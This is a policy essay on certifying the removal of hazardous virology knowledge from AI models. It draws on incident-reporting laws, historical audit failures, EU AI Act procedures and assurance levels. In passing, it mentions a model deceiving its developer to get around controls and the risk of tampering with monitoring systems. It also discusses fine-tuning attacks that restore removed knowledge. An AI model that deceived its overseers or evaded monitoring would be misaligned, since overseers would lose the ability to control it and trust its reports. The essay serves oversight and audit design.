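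New York's rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if the danger is imminent. The 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law modelled on the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The law also requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

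A failed spot-check would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. The two states' definitions are nearly identical and cover four kinds of incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). Three involve actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Answering questions about enhancing viruses fits none of these. Both laws also exclude from catastrophic risk any information available elsewhere in substantially similar form, which would cover much of what is in published virology papers.

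The laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than 1/4,000 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

California's law has already proved narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that the state will need to ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

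The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it too defines these by the harm they cause. Drug manufacturers, however, must report a distributed batch that fails a test whether or not it has hurt anyone.

Other parts of California's law could still apply to a failed spot-check. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they deploy a new frontier model. If the spot-check was part of such an assessment, the summary should reflect the failure. The law also forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that kept advertising the removal of weapons knowledge after a confirmed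 failure would have trouble using that defence.

A certifier can close the gap through its contract with the developer, without waiting for legislators. The contract could require both sides to report any failed test of a released model to the regulator within three working days, and could make the certificate lapse if the developer doesn't.

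## Certified processes that hid defective products

Process checks have sometimes given people confidence in dangerous products. In four well-documented cases, a regulator or auditor had approved the manufacturer's processes, but defective products still reached the public. The products were a polio vaccine, a breast implant, a blood-pressure drug and peanut butter.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

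Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Six companies had licences to make it in 1955, as Roos recounts for History.com. Salk measured how much live virus remained at several points during the treatment, and the logarithm of the amount fell in a straight line over time. Laboratories could not measure live virus below a certain level, so he extended the line to calculate how much longer the treatment had to last. Makers of heat-sterilised drugs calculate sterility in much the same way.

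Clumps like those that complicate viral clearance can make such a line misleading. Suppose a millilitre of liquid starts with a million live virus particles, and the treatment kills 90% of them every 12 hours. After three days one particle is left, and extending the line to day six gives one live particle per million one-millilitre doses. If one particle in a billion sits inside a clump that formaldehyde can't penetrate, the measurements from the first three days would look the same, because the protected particles are too rare to affect them. But on day six the vaccine would contain one live particle per thousand doses, a thousand times the predicted number.

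The companies made far larger volumes than Salk had. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist who wrote a history of the incident, puts much of the blame on the filters at Cutter Laboratories in California, which let through bits of cell that shielded the virus.

The safety tests were too small to catch live virus reliably. If a laboratory checks 500 millilitres of vaccine that contains one live particle per litre, it misses the virus 61% of the time, even with a perfect test. At that concentration, a batch of 100,000 doses would contain about 100 live particles. The government released the first batches mainly on the basis of the manufacturers' written records, which covered only the batches they wanted to sell. A company that found live virus in a batch and threw the batch away didn't have to report that its process had failed.

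Vaccination began in April, when there was little natural polio, so cases among vaccinated children stood out. Neal Nathanson, one of the federal investigators, recalls in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* how they gathered reports from state health departments and traced the cases to two lots from Cutter. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 polio cases, many of them paralytic, to Cutter's vaccine. Offit's history counts ten deaths and estimates that another 40,000 people had mild infections. *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) analysed cases linked to some lots from a second manufacturer, so the fault may not have been Cutter's alone.

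The government suspended the programme in May. Its new rules required a second filtration to remove clumps, larger test samples, and evidence that a manufacturer could kill the virus in consecutive batches. A later account, also called *The Cutter Incident*, attributes effective federal regulation of vaccines to the disaster.

In the example, a larger spot-check of three litres instead of half a litre would raise the chance of finding live virus from 39% to 95%. But confirming the predicted rate of one particle in a million doses would require testing about 3,000 litres, so no practical test could have replaced a correct understanding of the process.

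A developer would make a similar mistake by assuming that a filter misses oddly written documents at the same rate as typical ones, or that a trend in small models continues in much larger ones. The certifier should also ask for the results of every model the developer trained and abandoned.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. The European Union leaves much of the approval of such devices to notified bodies, which governments authorise and manufacturers hire. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which audited and certified its quality system.

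PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV announced every visit in advance and never examined an implant or the company's business records. PIP's founder later admitted that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV.

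French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Estimates of how many women received PIP implants start at about 300,000. A British government review found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast*, 2017). They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. That duty does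 little to stop a company that hides the evidence, because an auditor who reads only what the company provides is unlikely to find it.

The court left compensation to national law, and national courts had already disagreed about it. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court held TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had until then rejected such claims.

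In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and test samples of the product. It also recommended comparing the quantity of important raw materials a company had bought with the quantity of finished products. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required unannounced audits at least once every five years and tests of an adequate sample.

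A small spot-check could have exposed PIP. If three-quarters of its implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that tested three would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one defective implant. The laboratory would have had to get the implants from hospitals, though, because PIP could have supplied good ones for testing.

A developer could commit the same kind of fraud by showing an auditor a working filter and then training on unfiltered text, or by submitting one model for testing and selling another. Checking document counts and computing logs guards against training on unfiltered text, much as checking PIP's invoices might have exposed the wrong gel.

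Brundage and colleagues conclude from the history of financial auditing that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They argue that an auditing regime must either state which kinds of deception it doesn't cover or invest in unusually deep access, thorough testing and strong penalties for lying. TÜV did neither when it issued its certificate, and patients had no way of knowing that.

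### Valsartan

Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. In November 2011, it approved a new manufacturing process to increase yield and lower costs. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the company failed to adequately assess whether a solvent in the new process could lead to toxic by-products. One by-product was NDMA, a probable human carcinogen.

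The company's routine tests were not designed to find NDMA. Manufacturers usually test for identity, purity and known impurities, and the FDA's *General Advice* to makers of this class of drug warns that such tests are unlikely to detect NDMA or other nitrosamines.

Huahai's own chromatograms, charts that show each substance in a sample as a peak, contained a clue. Staff knew about an unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would appear, but they considered it noise and didn't investigate. The charts for validation batches made in 2012 already had at least one such peak. In June 2018, more than six years after the change, a customer complained about an unknown peak in its own tests, which turned out to be NDMA.

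Huahai blamed the solvent after an investigation and concluded that only one of its processes was affected. The FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process that didn't use the solvent. Nitrosamines could also come from contaminated raw materials, or from used solvents that contractors had recovered in equipment shared by several customers. Some manufacturers found nitrosamines in their drugs even though their own processes couldn't have formed them.

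Huahai argued that predicting the problem would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA replied that common industry practice may fall short of its requirements. The company had a point, since the FDA hadn't foreseen the danger either. According to BioPharma Dive, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency probably knew about the process change but not that it could introduce this impurity. Ignoring the peak is harder to excuse, because the company could have identified it without predicting anything.

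The harm was probably small for each patient. The FDA's worst-case estimate was that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer over their lifetimes. Most patients received much less NDMA, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA announces commitment to resolve safety issue with ARB medications*. About 3,000 of any 8,000 Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, so doctors could never have noticed one more case, and only a chemical test could have revealed the problem.

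The FDA blocked imports from Huahai's factory. It also advised all makers of this class of drug to test every batch for nitrosamines until they had shown that their process and materials could not introduce any. In the audit risk model's terms, this meant treating control risk as high until they had evidence that it was low.

A chemist who identified every unexplained peak would have needed only a few batches, while repeating the existing purity tests on more batches would have achieved little. The FDA told Huahai to set up procedures for comparing its products' impurities with earlier data at suitable intervals. Such comparisons can reveal a new substance even if nobody has predicted it.

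A removal pipeline could fail in this way if a new training stage gave a model a dangerous ability that the certifier's questions didn't cover. Distilling the model from another company's unfiltered teacher could introduce such an ability, just as a purchased solvent can introduce a contaminant. A certifier could look for these abilities by comparing each new model with its predecessor on a wide range of topics. It should retest any apparent improvement with new questions before dismissing it as noise.

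### Peanut Corporation of America

In March 2008, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking spent a day at a Georgia factory owned by the Peanut Corporation of America. He rated its overall food safety "superior", with a score of 910 out of 1,000. The factory was already shipping, or would soon ship, peanut products contaminated with salmonella.

Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a law firm's copy of a New York Times investigation, describes how the audit went wrong. The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. He was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. According to people familiar with the audit, he asked for more than one day, but the company agreed to pay for extra time only in future audits. He checked that the factory had a system for testing its products but didn't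 ask for any salmonella test results. Federal investigators later found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella as early as June 2007.

The company also retested failed products until they passed. AIB's president told Food Engineering that, according to information he had received, seven tests in early 2008 were positive for salmonella, and that the company shipped the products after negative retests. Bacteria are often unevenly spread through food, so a negative retest is weak evidence that a product is safe.

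According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, officials at a peanut company fabricated certificates stating that its products were free of pathogens when nobody had tested them or when tests had found pathogens. A judge sentenced the company's president to 28 years in prison.

The contamination was discovered because people fell ill and Minnesota's agriculture department found the outbreak strain in an open jar of peanut butter. The CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) counted 714 people with confirmed infections in 46 states. Nine people died, 166 went to hospital, and companies recalled 3,918 products, according to HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak*. The CDC projected that the total number of cases, including unreported ones, exceeded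 22,000.

In February 2009, an FDA official told Congress that inspectors would start collecting samples for bacterial testing whenever they entered a food factory (Claims Journal, 2009). Until then, they had done so only when they suspected a problem. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required most food factories to identify their hazards and keep written plans for controlling them.

Paying the auditor gives a company influence over the result, but the evidence on how much this mattered is mixed. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé's own auditors found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella at the Georgia factory in 2002. They found similar problems at the same manufacturer's Texas factory in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from either.

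However, the insurer AIG paid for another audit in 2008, which gave the Georgia factory 91 out of 100, and AIG then sold the company recall insurance. State inspectors also found only minor problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could be well placed to fund AI audits because they have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. AIG had that interest, but the audit it paid for wasn't tough, so the auditor's time and expertise probably mattered too.

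The simplest check would have been to ask the company for the existing test results and, if it refused or supplied forged ones, to sample the food independently. If 5% of portions were contaminated, an outside laboratory would have had to test 59 portions for a 95% chance of finding salmonella.

An AI auditor could repeat AIB's mistake by confirming that a developer tests its models for virology knowledge but not reading the results. An auditor who understands machine learning but not virology might also fail to recognise a dangerous answer. The auditor should ask for every test the developer has run, including those it later replaced with a retest, and should bring a specialist in the subject.

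### Comparing the four failures

| Case | Why the process looked sound | Who discovered the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | Salk's line didn't allow for protected virus | Public health investigators | Weeks |
| PIP | The company hid the industrial gel during announced visits | French authorities | Years |
| Valsartan | Nobody had predicted the by-product | A customer | More than six years |
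| Peanut Corporation | The auditor had little time and didn't ask for test results | Public health investigators and a state laboratory | At least a year and a half after the first known positive test |

Only the Cutter case clearly called for more of the standard testing. Catching the defects at PIP required testing products from outside the factory, and catching the contamination in valsartan required a test that wasn't limited to known impurities. At the Peanut Corporation, ordinary tests had worked, but the company concealed the results. A certifier who only added more questions to the same exam would therefore fix only the kind of failure seen in the Cutter case.

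Better process audits would have helped too. In the last three cases, the evidence was already in the manufacturer's files, in invoices, charts or test results. An auditor could have found it without new testing, but would have needed the authority to see original records and enough expertise to recognise what was wrong with them.

Health officials could trace illness to a vaccine or a jar of peanut butter, but an AI model that reveals how to enhance a virus may cause no visible harm for years and then cause a great deal at once. The valsartan case is a more useful precedent, because companies that build products on a certified model will often test it for their own purposes, as the valsartan customer did. The certifier should make it easy for them to report any unexpected knowledge they find.

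### Famous failures and quiet successes

These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they can't show how often checks fail. AIB said it had inspected more than 10,000 food production sites in the year before the peanut scandal. If a factory passes an audit and no illness is traced to it, nobody investigates whether the audit was any good. The factory may have been clean all along, fixed a problem because of the audit, or sold contaminated food that made people ill without being detected. Such illness is easy to miss, since only about 3% of the estimated infections in the peanut outbreak were officially reported.

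Successful checks can be just as hard to see. Nestlé's refusal to buy from the Peanut Corporation made news only because Congress investigated the outbreak, seven years after Nestlé's first visit.

Comparing businesses associated with outbreaks to other businesses gives better evidence. Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013), in *Audits and inspections are never enough*, cite a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee over seven years, which found no difference in scores between restaurants associated with outbreaks and the others. They also cite a ten-year study of American railroads, in which high audit scores were partly associated with better compliance with the law but didn't necessarily mean better safety. They found no similar study of food companies' audit scores.

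Neither study covers anything much like a removal pipeline, but both suggest that an overall score is a poor guide to the worst risks. One reason may be that a high total can hide a single fatal gap. Henry Waxman, a member of Congress, pointed out that an earlier audit of the Georgia factory had recorded no critical control points, the steps at which a manufacturer controls a hazard. He took this to mean that the company had no plan to kill salmonella. A removal certificate should therefore require a developer to pass every critical step, such as running the filter on all the data, however good its other paperwork is.

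A certifier could also test its auditors without waiting for a disaster. Someone outside the audit team could prepare 20 small removal pipelines and sabotage ten of them, such as by turning off the filter for a late batch of data or submitting a different model for testing. If the auditors caught all ten, the certifier could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 26% of faults like these. The other ten pipelines would show how often the auditors raise false alarms.

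## Who could issue and enforce such a certificate

Nobody appears to issue removal certificates yet, but a certification scheme could start from either European law or the outside evaluations that leading developers already commission of their models. The law combines process audits with possible tests for a few other kinds of AI.

### The AI Act's third-party assessment

Annex VII of the European Union's AI Act sets out the procedure closest to a combined certificate. The assessor is a notified body, the same kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI) and the technical documentation for the specific AI system, with access to the training and test data where necessary.

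A notified body must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model's parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. A certifier of knowledge removal would need to be able to change the parameters from the start, so that it could run its own fine-tuning attacks. It would also have to test every model, no matter how good the documentation is.

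Other parts of Annex VII would suit removal better. The provider must report planned changes, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and may retest certified systems. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A similar rule for removal would stop a developer from patching a badly filtered model with unlearning.

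Very few AI systems have to go through this procedure. The Act treats certain uses of AI in eight areas as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that only one of these areas, biometrics, can require a notified body. Even there, a provider that has fully applied the official standards may assess itself. In the other seven areas, providers always assess themselves. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for those products. General-purpose models have separate rules, so a language model that can explain how to enhance a virus doesn't need an Annex VII certificate.

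The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Knowledge removal doesn't yet have an agreed test, so an official scheme for it would probably take even longer.

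### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the right kind of model but doesn't provide for a certificate. It gives makers of the riskiest general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk that a model helps someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but they can respond with measures other than removing the knowledge from the model.

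The code's testing standards would be useful to a certifier. Signatories must check that their safeguards work under attack, including fine-tuning attacks where appropriate. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test questions without permission, which would help a certifier keep its questions secret.

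Signatories must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own. They can rely on their own evaluators alone if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create any materially different risk scenario, must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and must have no known differences from it that could materially increase the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

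This exemption would be risky for knowledge removal. A model treated with circuit breaking could easily score lower than its reference model on a quick exam, even though further training on Wikipedia would bring the knowledge back. The signatory would have to recognise that weakness under the third condition. A model can also serve as a reference without the code's full assessment if it was on the market before the code appeared and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A certifier should accept only reference models that have passed a full test.

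### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor can conclude from different amounts of access. The table summarises what they expected of each level in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly putting questions to one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that are harder to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
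| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs and data, and interviews | Careless work and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Possibly early 2027 |
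| 4. Very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper estimated dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they know the work well but could also benefit from more demand for it.

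A certificate of removal would need at least level 2, because at level 1 the auditor doesn't see the training data and has to accept the developer's description of the filter. At level 2, the auditor could rerun the filter on a sample of the data and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Reconciling every document from intake to training would require level 3, which gives full access to the data. A level 2 certificate should therefore state that it relies on the developer's honesty about everything the auditor didn't sample.

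### Access for outside evaluators

The outside evaluations that developers commission mostly cover particular abilities. Gomez and colleagues cite METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside checks extended to a company's governance and internal controls, which a process audit would have to cover.

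Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer does grant deeper access, it usually negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving auditors deeper access, because it could expose trade secrets or model weights to theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored, company-issued devices, with penalties for anyone who mishandles what they see. They also want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, so that developers can't use these disputes to delay an audit.

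A certifier would also need firm terms on publication. The contract should list the facts that the developer can't redact, including the result and the size of the attacks. It should also let the certifier tell the regulator about a failed test immediately, because people could be using the model during any delay in publication.

### What the certificate would state

The example below is for an invented model whose developer filtered the training data and plans to publish the weights.

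| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge covered | Named topics in virology, as defined in a dated document |
| Model version | Hash of the tested file, with no search tool or other software attached |
| Process audit | Level 2. The filter caught all 300 seeded documents, so it probably misses less than 1% of documents like them |
| Questions | No right answers to 149 new questions that can't be guessed, which gives 95% confidence that the model can answer fewer than 2% of such questions |
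| Attack budget | Four different fine-tuning attacks, each with up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with the best score reached and a reference model's score under the same attacks |
| Confidence reached | A 1.2% chance of residual knowledge if the chance before testing was 20%, or 4.7% if it was 50% |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if a listed assumption fails |
| Known exclusions | Other topics, untested languages, information supplied in the prompt, larger attacks, and deception by the developer |
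| Interests | Who paid the certifier, who chose it, and what the developer redacted |

The confidence figures assume that residual knowledge would show in at least 2% of answers. Suppressed knowledge might show less often, so the certificate has to report the attack results separately instead of combining everything into one score.

The 12-month limit is a judgement. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates for high-risk systems last up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a four-year certificate could still be valid after 13 more releases. They also expect assurance about a model to become outdated faster than assurance about a company's governance, because new attacks keep appearing. A certifier could therefore treat its findings about who controls the filter as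 valid for longer than its test results.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings lapse automatically would also apply here. The certificate could list the assumption that nobody knows a way to restore the knowledge with fewer resources than the tested attacks used. If someone published such a method, the certificate would lapse until the certifier had tried it, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. A lapse would mean only that the evidence was out of date, unlike a withdrawal, which would mean that the certificate had been wrong or that the developer had broken its terms.

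### Giving the certificate force

A private certifier can withdraw a certificate, but it can't take a model off the market. In Europe, the Commission would be the natural enforcer because it alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model and ordering a recall, were due to start in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission could treat a removal certificate as evidence that a developer has reduced a risk, and treat the certificate's lapse or withdrawal as a reason to investigate.

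Customers could act sooner by requiring a valid removal certificate in their purchasing contracts. Brundage and colleagues similarly want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. They also think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a developer that withheld its filter logs without a good reason would be refused a certificate, rather than given one that omitted the process audit.

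Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the certificate would have to be a condition of publication. Without a new law, only the developer could impose that condition.

### Objections to certification

Certificates could make people too confident. In the earlier example with 69 questions, a certified model has a 5.9% chance of still holding the knowledge. If 20 models are certified at that rate and the failures are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one holds it, and someone looking for hazardous knowledge needs only one. An accurate certificate for one model can also mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved flagship model and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

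Without a certificate, regulators and the public usually have only the developer's own claim, which tends to be vaguer and harder to check. The certificate is an improvement for a regulator who reads its exclusions, but it may not be for a member of the public who sees only a logo, so the certifier shouldn't license a logo.

Payment by the developer is a more serious problem, as the peanut factory's audit suggested. Under Annex VII, a provider can normally choose its notified body, though it must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another. The 2026 amendments change this in a small group of cases. When a high-risk system is built on its provider's own general-purpose model and needs a third-party assessment, the Commission generally appoints the notified body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission, which can remove it for poor work. Extending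 this arrangement to removal certificates would take away most of the incentive to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues go further at level 3 by requiring someone other than the audited company to pay.

Certification also creates dangerous material. The certifier needs hazardous documents for seeding and fine-tuning, and a successful attack leaves it with a model that has the hazardous knowledge. The certifier can reduce the danger by running attacks on isolated computers, deleting the altered weights afterwards, and dividing the work so that few people see everything. For the most sensitive subjects, a government laboratory would be a better certifier than a private firm. The certificate could also help an attacker if its exclusions identify a dangerous technique that nobody tested for. The public version should describe such gaps broadly and leave the details to a confidential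 version for the regulator.

Audit costs would burden small developers most. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models might cost about $65,000 in computing, assuming $4 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Even a level 1 audit would cost about five to nine times as much.

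Current European rules mostly spare such developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 400 times as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code write that they expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts most open-source AI systems, but not those that are high-risk, carry out a prohibited practice or have transparency duties.

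Small developers that want a certificate could share most of the cost. A certifier could audit one filtered dataset, which any developer could then use for training. Each developer would pay only for tests of its own model and a check that it had used the dataset unchanged. Testing a model of *Deep Ignorance*'s size with 149 questions and four attacks would cost about $8,000, at $50 a question and $50 to $170 an attack, not counting staff time. Publishing the weights makes a certificate easier to check, because any qualified laboratory can repeat the tests without asking the developer for access.
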